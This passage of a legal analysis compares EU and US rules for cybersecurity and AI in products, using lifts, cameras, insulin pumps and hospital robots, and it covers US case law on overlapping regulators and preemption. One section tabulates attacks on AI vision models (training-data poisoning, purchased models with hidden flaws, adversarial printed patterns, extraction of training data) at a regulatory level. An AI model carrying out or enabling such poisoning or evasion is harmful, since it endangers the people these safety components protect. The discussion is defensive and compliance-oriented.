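For other products, Article 2(5) lets the Commission limit or switch off the Cyber Resilience Act by delegated act. Doing so must be consistent with the overall regulatory framework for those products, and the sectoral rules must achieve "the same or a higher level of protection". The clause resembles the AI Act's equivalence clause, but it has no deadline, and the Commission must first decide whether a limitation is necessary. The comparison is also with the act as a whole instead of requirement by requirement, which makes it easier to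 argue that strong encryption rules compensate for a missing duty to supply updates. The better reading is that the Commission may switch off the act only for the risks that the sectoral rules cover, because those rules can't give equal protection against risks they don't address.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not exclude machinery, so the maker of a forklift with Wi-Fi must meet the security requirements of both the Act and the machinery law and follow both assessment procedures. Legislators expect compliance with the Act to help manufacturers meet the machinery law's rules on tampering and control systems, but manufacturers have to demonstrate the overlap.

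### How cybersecurity compliance counts under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attackers. Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
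- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that act's requirements.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15.

For example, an internet-connected lift might use AI to monitor its doors and stop them from closing on people. The lift's maker can prove the AI's cybersecurity once, under the Cyber Resilience Act, but must prove its accuracy and robustness separately.

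Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added in 2026, refers to these conditions and gives the same result. According to a recital to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the purpose was to make the existing rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The article helps a lift maker who reads only the AI Act, but it doesn't remove any requirement.

Under both provisions, the system "shall be deemed to comply". Harmonised standards create only a presumption of compliance, which an authority can rebut. Under the deeming rule, an authority would instead have to show that the lift fails one of the three conditions. This may make little practical difference, because a lift with a serious security hole would probably fail the first condition.

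The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, which for the lift is the one in lifts law. One notified body can check compliance with both laws if an authority has verified that it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's criteria. An exception is meant to stop the AI Act from weakening the checks on important or critical products. For example, an AI system that manages a telecoms network might be high-risk because it protects critical infrastructure. The AI Act would let its provider assess it without a notified body. But network management systems are important products, so the provider needs a notified body for the cybersecurity part unless it has fully applied suitable standards or holds a suitable certificate.

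The deeming rule does not cover machinery, because Articles 12(1) and 42(3) refer to Article 15 of the AI Act, not to the version that the Commission must write into machinery law. Unless the Commission adds a similar rule, the forklift maker will have to show that its cybersecurity work also satisfies the machinery version.

### Do attacks on the AI itself stay covered?

Article 15 requires providers to address, where appropriate, attacks aimed at the AI model, such as poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to make it err. The security requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act don't mention AI. The table compares these requirements with four attacks on the lift's door camera.

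| Attack | Example | Closest rule in the Cyber Resilience Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An intruder adds doctored images to the training set, so the AI ignores people in yellow jackets | Integrity of data that the product stores, sends or processes | Poor, because the tampering happens before the product exists |
| Model poisoning | The maker buys a ready-made model that contains a hidden flaw | Due diligence on components from other companies | Fair, but this duty is outside Annex I |
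| Manipulated input | A printed pattern on a bag makes the AI miss the person carrying it | Protection from unauthorised access | Poor, because the attacker only has to stand in front of the camera |
| Data extraction | Repeated queries reveal faces from the training set | Confidentiality of data | Fair |

Annex I also has a general requirement of "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which can cover all four attacks if the manufacturer's risk assessment does. According to a recital, this assessment should take into account data poisoning and adversarial attacks (manipulated inputs). Without the third condition, protection would depend heavily on that recital, which creates no duty by itself. The third condition solves most of this problem, because a manufacturer that has ignored data poisoning has not achieved the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

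So the requirement still applies, but the proof of compliance may be weak. The declaration of conformity identifies the product and the standards used, but it doesn't have to include test results. A maker could declare that the lift meets Article 15 without having tested it on any manipulated images. The evidence should be in the technical documentation, so protection depends on someone reading it. A notified body would normally read it for a lift, but many high-risk systems outside product law need no outside assessment.

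Some of the Cyber Resilience Act's rules also fit AI badly. Products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, yet researchers have known for years that manipulated images can fool vision models, and no complete fix exists. The rule might ban most AI cameras if the act did not limit it in two ways. It covers only vulnerabilities that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", and it applies only where the risk assessment makes it relevant. A pattern that fools the lift's camera only in a laboratory would probably not count, but one that works on a bag in a real lobby would.

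If the maker discovers such a pattern after sale, the two laws could conflict. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a fix without delay, and a security update that only reduces risk normally needs no new assessment under that act. But fixing a vision model may mean retraining it, which can require a new assessment under the AI Act unless the original one covered the retraining. Nobody can plan for every attack, so a provider might still have to choose between leaving a known weakness open for weeks and releasing a model that no one has reassessed.

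It can also be unclear which part of Article 15 applies. If a child's striped raincoat happens to confuse the camera, that is a problem of accuracy or robustness, which the deeming rule does not cover, but it is a cybersecurity problem if an attacker prints the same stripes on a bag. The model's flaw is the same, so the maker should test for both accidental confusion and deliberate attacks.

Bertuzzi's *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (2025) reported that the Commission was planning guidance on how the AI Act interacts with cyber rules and had set up a work stream with national AI authorities. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) has entries on how the act interacts with radio, machinery and aviation law, but none on the AI Act. In July 2026 the Commission published more than 80 pages of general guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act,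 and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this guidance as non-binding but likely to influence authorities and notified bodies.

### Wireless products and the high-risk class

An AI safety component in a wireless product can be high-risk if the Radio Equipment Directive requires a third-party assessment. The directive always lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves. It requires assessment by a third party, called a notified body, only for other matters, mainly use of the radio spectrum, and only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the harmonised standards. On a broad reading of the original AI Act, this requirement made the AI high-risk even though the assessment had nothing to do with the AI or with safety.

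Under Article 6(1c), which legislators added in 2026, a third-party assessment doesn't count if the product needs it "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". The article gives the distribution of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples, but only where they do not affect health and safety. An assessment of interference that could stop a pacemaker would therefore still count, and arguably so would an outside check of whether a device can reach the emergency services.

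Since radio law rarely requires an outside check for safety reasons, few products will now become high-risk through it. For example, a Wi-Fi camera might raise an alarm when its AI detects a swimmer in trouble. The AI is plausibly a safety component, because people may drown if it fails. But it won't be high-risk through radio law, because that depends on why the outside check is required, not on how much harm the AI could do. The same camera might need an assessment by a notified body as a security product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but that act is not in Annex I, so its assessments cannot make AI high-risk either. The general product safety rules may still require the alarm to be safe, but no law specifically requires its maker to check whether the training images included children.

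### What happens to the radio cybersecurity rules

Since 1 August 2025, cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required certain wireless products to protect networks from harm, personal data from misuse and users from fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals these rules from 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Commission is repealing them because it considers that the newer act contains all their elements and that manufacturers should not face both sets of rules at once.

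The repeal is tidier than leaving courts to decide whether the later law prevails. It takes effect on the day the replacement starts, so there is no gap for most products. The radio rules continue to apply to equipment that manufacturers placed on the market between 1 August 2025 and 10 December 2027, and authorities can still act against it.

Vehicles may lose some protection through the repeal of the radio rules. Those rules exempted vehicles from the requirements on privacy and fraud, but not from the requirement to protect networks. Because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles, the repeal leaves network protection to vehicle law, mainly UN Regulation 155. The loss may be small, since Regulation 155 also deals with attacks on connected vehicles, but the Commission's stated reason for the repeal, avoiding a double burden, does not apply to vehicles.

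The date of sale also matters for ordinary products. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply to each unit, so a camera that the manufacturer first supplies in January 2028 must meet them even if the model dates from 2026. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts later units of an older model. A camera sold in November 2027 stays under the radio rules unless someone substantially modifies it, so its owner has no right under the Cyber Resilience Act to five years of security updates.

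### The same flaw in a camera and an insulin pump

Suppose a home camera and an insulin pump contain the same wireless component, which accepts commands without checking who sent them. In December 2026 criminals start to exploit the flaw in both products. They can watch a family through the camera and change a patient's dose through the pump.

| | Home camera | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements | Radio rules, then the Cyber Resilience Act for units sold from 11 December 2027 | Device law, plus Article 15 of the AI Act from August 2028 if high-risk AI sets the dose |
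| What the maker must report | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health |
| Whom it tells | A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The national authority for medical devices |
| Deadline | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline, or 2 for a serious public health threat |
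| When users hear | After the maker becomes aware, with no fixed deadline | Without delay once the maker takes corrective action in the field |

The camera maker's duty also covers cameras it sold years ago. If it fails to warn users in time, the CSIRT can warn them itself. The CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the camera is on sale, but may delay this for security reasons.

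The pump is the more dangerous product, but its maker generally has more time to report an incident and may not have to report it at all. If an attacker reads a patient's glucose levels without changing the dose, nobody's health is at risk, so it is probably not a serious incident under device law. Even a single look through the camera by a stranger triggers the 24-hour duty. Data protection law reduces the difference a little, because a company responsible for the stolen data must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

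Patients may also get some indirect protection if the component's maker sells it separately, because the component is then a product under the Cyber Resilience Act even though the finished pump is not. The component's maker must report the attacks within 24 hours and inform affected users, who should include the pump maker. This doesn't help if the flaw is in software that the pump maker wrote for itself.

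The camera's reporting rules have weaknesses too. The act's provisions on fines don't apply until December 2027, so manufacturers that miss the deadline before then won't face them. Even afterwards, small companies won't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. It is also hard to prove when the reporting period began. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission counts from when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, but the reporting platform did not record that moment at launch. Manufacturers have to prove it from their own records.

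### The same two products in the United States

US law gives the pump much more protection before sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in late 2022, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly and includes devices with Bluetooth or a USB port. A manufacturer that applies for FDA authorisation must submit a list of the software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches on a justified regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

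The FDA can refuse a pump whose application lacks this information, and a manufacturer that neglects its security processes or patches breaks federal law. Section 524B therefore covers requirements, proof, follow-up and sanctions. It does not mention AI, but the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider.

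Section 524B applies only to applications submitted since 29 March 2023, so it does not cover older pumps unless their makers need a new authorisation. Pumps can stay in use for years. In 2019 Medtronic recalled some older MiniMed pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings. The company could not fix them with an update, so patients had to switch to other models.

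Section 524B also sets no deadline for warning the FDA of an attack, but the general rules for devices do. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. It must normally report a change to the pump or a recall made to reduce a health risk within ten working days of starting it.

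In 2024 the FCC created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for wireless consumer products such as the camera. Manufacturers could apply for it after an accredited laboratory had tested the product. A code beside the mark would lead buyers to details such as how long the maker will supply updates. The FCC excluded FDA-regulated medical devices, motor vehicles and vehicle equipment because other agencies already oversee their safety. The Cyber Resilience Act has similar exclusions, but under the FCC programme an excluded pump loses only the chance of a label, and a covered camera has no duty to meet the criteria.

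The label has also stalled. UL Solutions, which the FCC had chosen as the programme's lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025 after the agency opened an inquiry into the company's ties with China. No product carried the mark at that point. Camera buyers have therefore had to rely mainly on enforcement after something goes wrong. In 2023, for example, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of failing to protect customers' cameras from hackers and from its own staff.

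## How does US law divide one product among federal regulators?

The home camera and the insulin pump have different American regulators because a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The FDA, for example, has power over medical devices, and OSHA has power over working conditions. A manufacturer deals with each agency separately and signs no single declaration covering them all.

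Congress settles some overlaps in the statutes themselves. For the rest, judges rely on rules of interpretation called canons. One canon, the American version of lex specialis, is that the specific provision governs the general one. Another is that courts give effect to both statutes if they can coexist. Lawyers can often cite either canon, so the outcome tends to depend on whether the two laws conflict, as it does at the CJEU.

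### The FDA cannot simply choose the stricter regime

Genus Medical Technologies sells Vanilla SilQ, a barium drink that makes a patient's digestive tract show up on X-rays. In 2017 the FDA warned the company that the drink was a drug. The FDA accepted that the drink also appeared to meet the definition of a medical device, but it had long regulated all such imaging agents as drugs for consistency. Genus estimated that clearing the drink as a device would cost about $60,000, while getting it approved as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus more than $186,000 every year.

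Every device also fits the definition of a drug. A drug is any article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A device has the same purpose, but it must be an instrument, machine or similar article, and it must not work mainly through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised. The FDA argued that Congress, by letting the definitions overlap, had left the agency to choose which one to apply.

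The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The majority held that the narrower definition governs, so the FDA must regulate a device as a device. The FDA had argued that the definitions did not conflict because one product can satisfy both. The judges answered that the definitions matter only for their consequences. Each set of rules is mandatory, and nobody had suggested putting a product through both, which would be "a breathtaking example of statutory redundancy". The majority also noted that Congress had matched the checks on devices to their risk, and that an FDA free to treat any device as a drug could demand clinical trials for a tongue depressor.

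This is whole-law lex specialis, and the court did not ask which regime would better protect people who drink barium. EU law does the opposite for medicines and devices. If a product fits both definitions and its classification is in doubt, it counts as a medicine.

The FDA can still find that a particular product is not a device. The majority said it was not obvious how a drink could be an "instrument" or a similar article, but left the question open because the FDA had not relied on that part of the definition. Judge Pillard, who agreed only with the result, thought that part showed that the two categories overlap only partly. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the FDA must now persuade judges that its interpretation is the best one.

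In December 2022, Congress overrode the result for some products by classifying contrast agents (which include barium drinks), radioactive drugs and certain over-the-counter drugs as drugs, not devices. The FDA can again apply its stricter drug rules to these products, but the court's reasoning still applies to everything else.

### Laws that run together

Coca-Cola sold a juice with the words "pomegranate blueberry" on its label. The juice was 99.4% apple and grape, 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets businesses sue competitors over misleading product descriptions. Two lower courts blocked the claim, mainly because the FDA had detailed rules on naming juice blends and had not forbidden this label.

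In *POM Wonderful LLC v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2014), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for POM. Coca-Cola argued that the specific food rules narrowed the general statute. POM replied that courts must enforce both statutes unless they are in "irreconcilable conflict". The justices didn't choose between these canons because POM won under either. The greater detail of the FDA's rules would matter only if it were impossible to implement both laws in full, and the justices saw no difficulty in doing so.

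Their main reason was that the statutes serve different purposes. The food law protects health and safety, and private parties cannot enforce it. The Lanham Act protects commercial interests and gives a remedy to competitors, who have a motive to sue. The FDA does not approve juice labels in advance or pursue every objectionable one, so blocking these suits would have left food labels less policed than those of many less regulated goods.

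The US government had proposed a compromise that would block suits only over what FDA rules specifically require or authorise, such as the juice's name. The Court refused to treat the FDA's rules as a ceiling on what the law can require. The CJEU took a different view in the Lidl pasta case, holding that the general rules cannot, in principle, prohibit a practice that meets all the specific food rules. An American food company that follows every specific rule can still be sued under the general law, although it may win, as Coca-Cola did before a jury in 2016.

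In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to two agencies. Massachusetts and others wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused, partly because cutting carbon dioxide would mean tightening mileage standards, which Congress had assigned to the Department of Transportation. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the department's responsibility for mileage did not excuse the EPA from its own duty. It said the two duties "may overlap", but the agencies could carry out both without inconsistency. The agencies later wrote joint rules for cars of model years 2012 to 2016.

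The EPA had relied on a 2000 case in which the Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as a drug or device. The justices found that case different in two ways. The FDA's statute would have required a complete ban on tobacco, while regulating car emissions would ban nothing. Congress had also passed a series of tobacco laws that made sense only if the FDA had no such power, and the EPA could not point to any similar laws.

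The judgment preserves an agency's power but does not guarantee that the agency will use it. The Court required the EPA only to base its reasons for acting or not acting on the statute, not to limit emissions. Cumulative application therefore protects people less in practice than on paper if one of the agencies does little.

### Workplace law yields only to real regulation

In June 1997 an explosion on Rig 52, a barge drilling for gas and oil in Louisiana waters, killed four workers and injured two. The Coast Guard investigated only what it called "purely vessel issues". It had never inspected the barge and said it lacked the expertise to analyse a well failure. OSHA then cited the operator, Mallard Bay Drilling, for failing to evacuate the crew promptly, prepare an emergency plan and train its workers. The penalty was $4,410 for each of the three citations.

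Mallard Bay did not deny the charges but argued that OSHA had no jurisdiction, because section 4(b)(1) of the workplace safety statute excludes working conditions over which another federal agency "exercise[s]" authority to regulate safety or health. An appeals court agreed because the Coast Guard had issued some safety rules for such vessels, including rules on life preservers and fire extinguishers.

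In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. An agency does not displace OSHA merely by having power it does not use, and if it regulates only some working conditions, it displaces OSHA only for those. The Coast Guard had no rules on the dangers of drilling from barges like Rig 52 in inland waters. On Mallard Bay's reading, a rule about the barge's toilets would have removed every other workplace protection on board, and the Court thought such gaps plainly inconsistent with the statute's purpose.

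This is close to hazard-by-hazard lex specialis, but with two weaknesses. First, an agency can displace OSHA by asserting comprehensive authority over a whole category, even without regulating each hazard. In 1983, for example, OSHA agreed not to enforce its law for the working conditions of seamen aboard vessels that the Coast Guard inspects, even for conditions that no Coast Guard rule addresses. Second, Section 4(b)(1) does not require the other agency's rule to be as protective as OSHA's, so a weak rule can displace a stronger OSHA rule on the same working condition.

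The Court did not define "working condition." Some lower courts define it by hazard, so fire and drowning would be separate conditions. Others define it by the area where an employee normally works, so another agency's rule about one hazard could remove OSHA's protection against others in the same place. The Court did not need to choose, because the Coast Guard had not regulated the conditions on Rig 52 under either definition.

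### Exclusion by definition

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) protects the public from unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. Congress limited its authority by excluding medical devices, drugs, motor vehicles and their equipment, aircraft, boats, food and some other products from the definition of a consumer product. Other statutes cover most of these. Congress can also use a definition to bring a product under the CPSC. In 2002 it declared that low-speed electric bicycles are consumer products and not motor vehicles, which put them under the CPSC instead of the road safety agency.

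Unlike section 4(b)(1), this exclusion doesn't require another agency to have regulated the hazard, so the CPSC can't regulate a device even if the FDA has no rule on the danger. Another clause in the same statute bars the CPSC from regulating a risk that OSHA, or agencies acting under clean air or atomic energy law, could sufficiently reduce. Under that clause, another agency's power can block the CPSC even if unused, which is the opposite of the result in *Mallard Bay*.

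A fitness band shows how this can leave a gap. In January 2026 the FDA expanded its "general wellness" category. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the category can now include non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, if the maker intends them solely for wellness and meets several other conditions. The FDA had earlier told the wearables company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was inherently medical.

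Suppose the band's battery burns someone's wrist. If the band is not a device, the CPSC can act, as it did in 2022 when it announced a recall of Fitbit's Ionic smartwatch over burns. If the band is legally a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate, the CPSC has no authority over it. The maker would be unwise to argue that the band is a device, because that would invite the FDA to regulate it, but the CPSC's power should not depend on whether a manufacturer is willing to take that risk.

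### One lead centre for a product with two parts

The FDA has separate centres for drugs, devices and biological products, so even a product that only the FDA regulates can have several reviewers. For a combination product, such as a drug-coated stent, Congress requires the agency to identify the primary mode of action, which is the one it expects to contribute most to the intended therapeutic effect. A conventional coated stent works mainly by holding an artery open, so the device centre leads the review and the drug centre advises on the coating. If the drug produced the main effect, the drug centre would lead.

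A company that is unsure how its product is classified can ask the FDA for a binding decision and recommend an answer. If the agency does not reply within 60 days, the company's recommendation becomes final. The FDA can then change the classification only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. This gives companies certainty, but a missed deadline can let them choose which part of the FDA reviews their product.

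Even after a lead centre is chosen, the manufacturing rules for both parts still apply through the combined system in 21 CFR Part 4. The lead centre must make sure the whole product is safe and effective. The approach resembles Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which selects one assessment procedure but keeps both sets of requirements.

### The hospital robot under US law

The robot that lifts patients is a device because it is a machine with a medical purpose and no chemical action. After *Genus*, the FDA could not regulate it as a drug merely because its AI vision system seemed risky. If the maker added a sedative cartridge for frightened patients, the robot would become a combination product. The FDA's device centre would probably take the lead, because the robot's main job would still be to move people.

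Several agencies share the robot, and each supplies different parts of a safety guarantee.

| Agency | Requirement | Proof before sale | Follow-up | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Reasonable safety and effectiveness for the medical use | Depends on the device's class and novelty | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Recall, seizure, penalties |
| FCC | Limits on radio emissions | Testing and authorisation | Checks on equipment already on sale | Fines, loss of authorisation |
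| OSHA | A workplace free of recognised serious hazards | None | Inspections, employers' injury records | Fines for the hospital |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Truthful advertising | None, though the maker needs evidence for its claims | Investigations | Orders, sometimes refunds |
| CPSC | None, because the robot is a device | None | None | None |

The proof the FDA requires is less certain than the table may suggest. The FDA generally exempts ordinary powered patient lifts from review before sale, but not products that use a fundamentally different technology, as a robot that steers itself by camera probably does. The maker should therefore expect a review, though a company might try to avoid one by insisting that its robot is just another lift.

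If the arm crushes a nurse's hand, both the FDA and OSHA have an interest. FDA reporting rules cover hospital employees whom a device seriously injures at work, so the hospital must normally inform the manufacturer. The hospital would have only a weak argument that this displaces OSHA, because a duty to report an injury does not regulate how nurses work beside the robot, and the FDA's design rules do not cover how a hospital trains them. The two agencies already share responsibility for needles. The FDA reviews them, and since 2001 OSHA has required hospitals to consider and use safer designs.

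If the FDA wrote rules on staff safety around hospital robots, OSHA could lose authority over that working condition, even if the FDA's rules were weaker than its own. Some nurses already lack OSHA's protection because the federal agency does not cover state and local government employers. Nurses at a county hospital depend on their state for protection, and nearly half of the states have no federally approved plan that covers them.

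The FCC could also keep a new foreign-made robot off the market on national security grounds, even if the FDA found it safe and effective. In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made advanced mobile robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, as reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale. The measure also covers robot vacuum cleaners, according to Campbell (2026), in *The US government's robot ban also includes vacuums*, so it may cover a hospital robot on wheels too, although early coverage such as Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) emphasised humanoids.

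### Which AI software the FDA regulates

The FDA regulates only some of the AI that hospitals use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
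- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

The program that finds tooth decay on X-rays fails the test on images, so it remains a device. The robot's vision system is part of a physical device, so it doesn't qualify for this exclusion either. A separate program might read a patient's chart, suggest how often to move the patient to prevent bedsores, and show the nurse the basis for its suggestion. That program could fall outside the FDA's authority, although the robot that moves the patient does not.

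The FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. It replaced a 2022 version that critics said added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), such software can now fall outside the device definition. Gonzalez and Newberger, who quote the guidance, explain more precisely that the software still fails the test, but that the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

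For now, developers get the same result whether their software meets Congress's test or falls under FDA enforcement discretion, but the difference matters for overlap. Software that meets the test is no longer a device, and only Congress can change the test. The FDA can end its enforcement discretion, because the software it covers is still a device. Until then, the legal requirements still apply to that software, but no one checks before sale that it meets them, and the statute still excludes it from the CPSC's authority.

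A program that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the policy. It loses that benefit if it uses genetic data with no established relevance, or if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor then has little time to question the answer. The guidance does not address predictions for the next week. In the EU, the same program would normally need a notified body, as the dental program does, and it would be high-risk if it used AI.

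When the FDA reduces its oversight, the FTC can still act on false claims. Holland & Knight (2026) call the FTC's current practice a "dual approach", in which it brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it. If the heart program's maker invented an accuracy figure, the FTC could sue, and after *POM Wonderful* a competitor might too. If the maker honestly reported poor accuracy, neither kind of suit would help patients.

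### New questions and few new agreements

Generative AI, which can answer open-ended questions, makes these boundaries even harder to apply. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sorts risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but asked the FDA to keep its use of "device" within the statutory definition.

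Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over AI that can do a doctor's job, and that there are worries about confusion between regulators. States license doctors, and the FDA reviews devices. A program that diagnoses and prescribes by itself resembles both a doctor and a device, and neither canon deals with this well because state medical boards do not work under a federal statute.

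Hospitals that build their own AI raise a similar problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regime for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. In the EU, hospital-made AI generally does not need assessment by a notified body, and Congress would have to decide whether to require an outside check.

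The FDA plans mostly to issue guidance in the coming year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency wants to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices, which has been in draft since January 2025. It also plans draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on surgical robots. None of this guidance would bind OSHA or the FCC.

Agencies can also divide work by agreement, as the Coast Guard and OSHA did. Under a 1971 agreement, for example, the FTC takes the lead on most advertising of medical devices. The agreements from 2026 concern other subjects:

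- In July the FDA agreed with California to coordinate oversight of imported medical products, as its list of *Domestic MOUs* records.
- Another, *MOU 225-26-007*, concerns cooperation with the Department of Veterans Affairs on treatments for addiction and mental illness.
- In July three departments and agencies updated their agreement on contaminants in food, which Bergeson, Aidala and Hutton (2026) describe in *Updated MOU between USDA, HHS, and EPA Addresses Drug Residues*.
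- In August the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to share non-public information, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA and SEC Enter MOU to Establish Information Sharing Framework* (2026).

The last could matter to AI companies indirectly, because it should help the two agencies catch a company that misleads investors about the status of an FDA review. An agreement between the FDA and OSHA would be more useful for the hospital robot. It could ensure that a report about a nurse's crushed hand reaches both OSHA, which can inspect the hospital, and the FDA, which can order a change to the robot. The agreement would need careful wording because, under *Mallard Bay*, giving the FDA comprehensive authority over hospital robots could displace OSHA even for hazards that the FDA had never addressed.

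## What happens to injury claims when one safety law displaces another?

The agencies that share oversight of the hospital robot can recall it, fine its maker or inspect the hospital, but none compensates a patient it injures. In the United States, compensation usually comes from a lawsuit under state tort law, the largely judge-made law on when people must pay for harm they cause. A jury that awards damages for a careless design also sets a kind of safety requirement, because other manufacturers will want to avoid the same verdict. Manufacturers therefore often argue preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law. If the argument succeeds, the federal requirement and its checks remain, but the injured person may have no remedy.

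Much depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states demand more than federal law requires, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose federal law requires a level of protection *f* and a state jury would require *s*. The manufacturer must reach the larger of the two under a floor, as under maximum assurance, but only *f* under a ceiling. Statutes rarely use either word, so courts have to work out which kind of rule a statute sets.

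### Medical devices

The preemption clause in the federal device statute bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. What the clause blocks depends on how the device reached the market.

Manufacturers of the riskiest devices may need premarket approval, which requires detailed evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most new devices that need FDA review instead go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In the 1980s the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval application and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission.

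Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart, was the likely cause. The FDA had cleared the lead through its 510(k) process in 1982, in a letter warning its maker, Medtronic, not to present the clearance as official approval. Lohr sued under Florida law, and Medtronic argued that the clearance was a federal design requirement that a jury could not add to.

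In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It said the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older device was dangerous, the new one might be too, and the FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form. All nine justices agreed that the design claim could go ahead. Five also allowed the claims about manufacturing and warnings, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to almost every device and were too general to displace state law. The Court added that a state may award damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one, which lawyers call a parallel claim.

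In 1996 a surgeon was widening one of Charles Riegel's coronary arteries with a Medtronic balloon catheter that had received premarket approval from the FDA two years earlier. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The surgeon inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel went onto life support and had an emergency bypass operation. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

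In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic, which made the catheter at issue. Premarket approval, unlike 510(k) clearance, is a safety review of the individual device, and the manufacturer must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Court treated tort duties as state "requirements", so a jury could not demand a safer catheter than the approved one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims the ruling can block: strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in anything from design and testing to labelling and sale.

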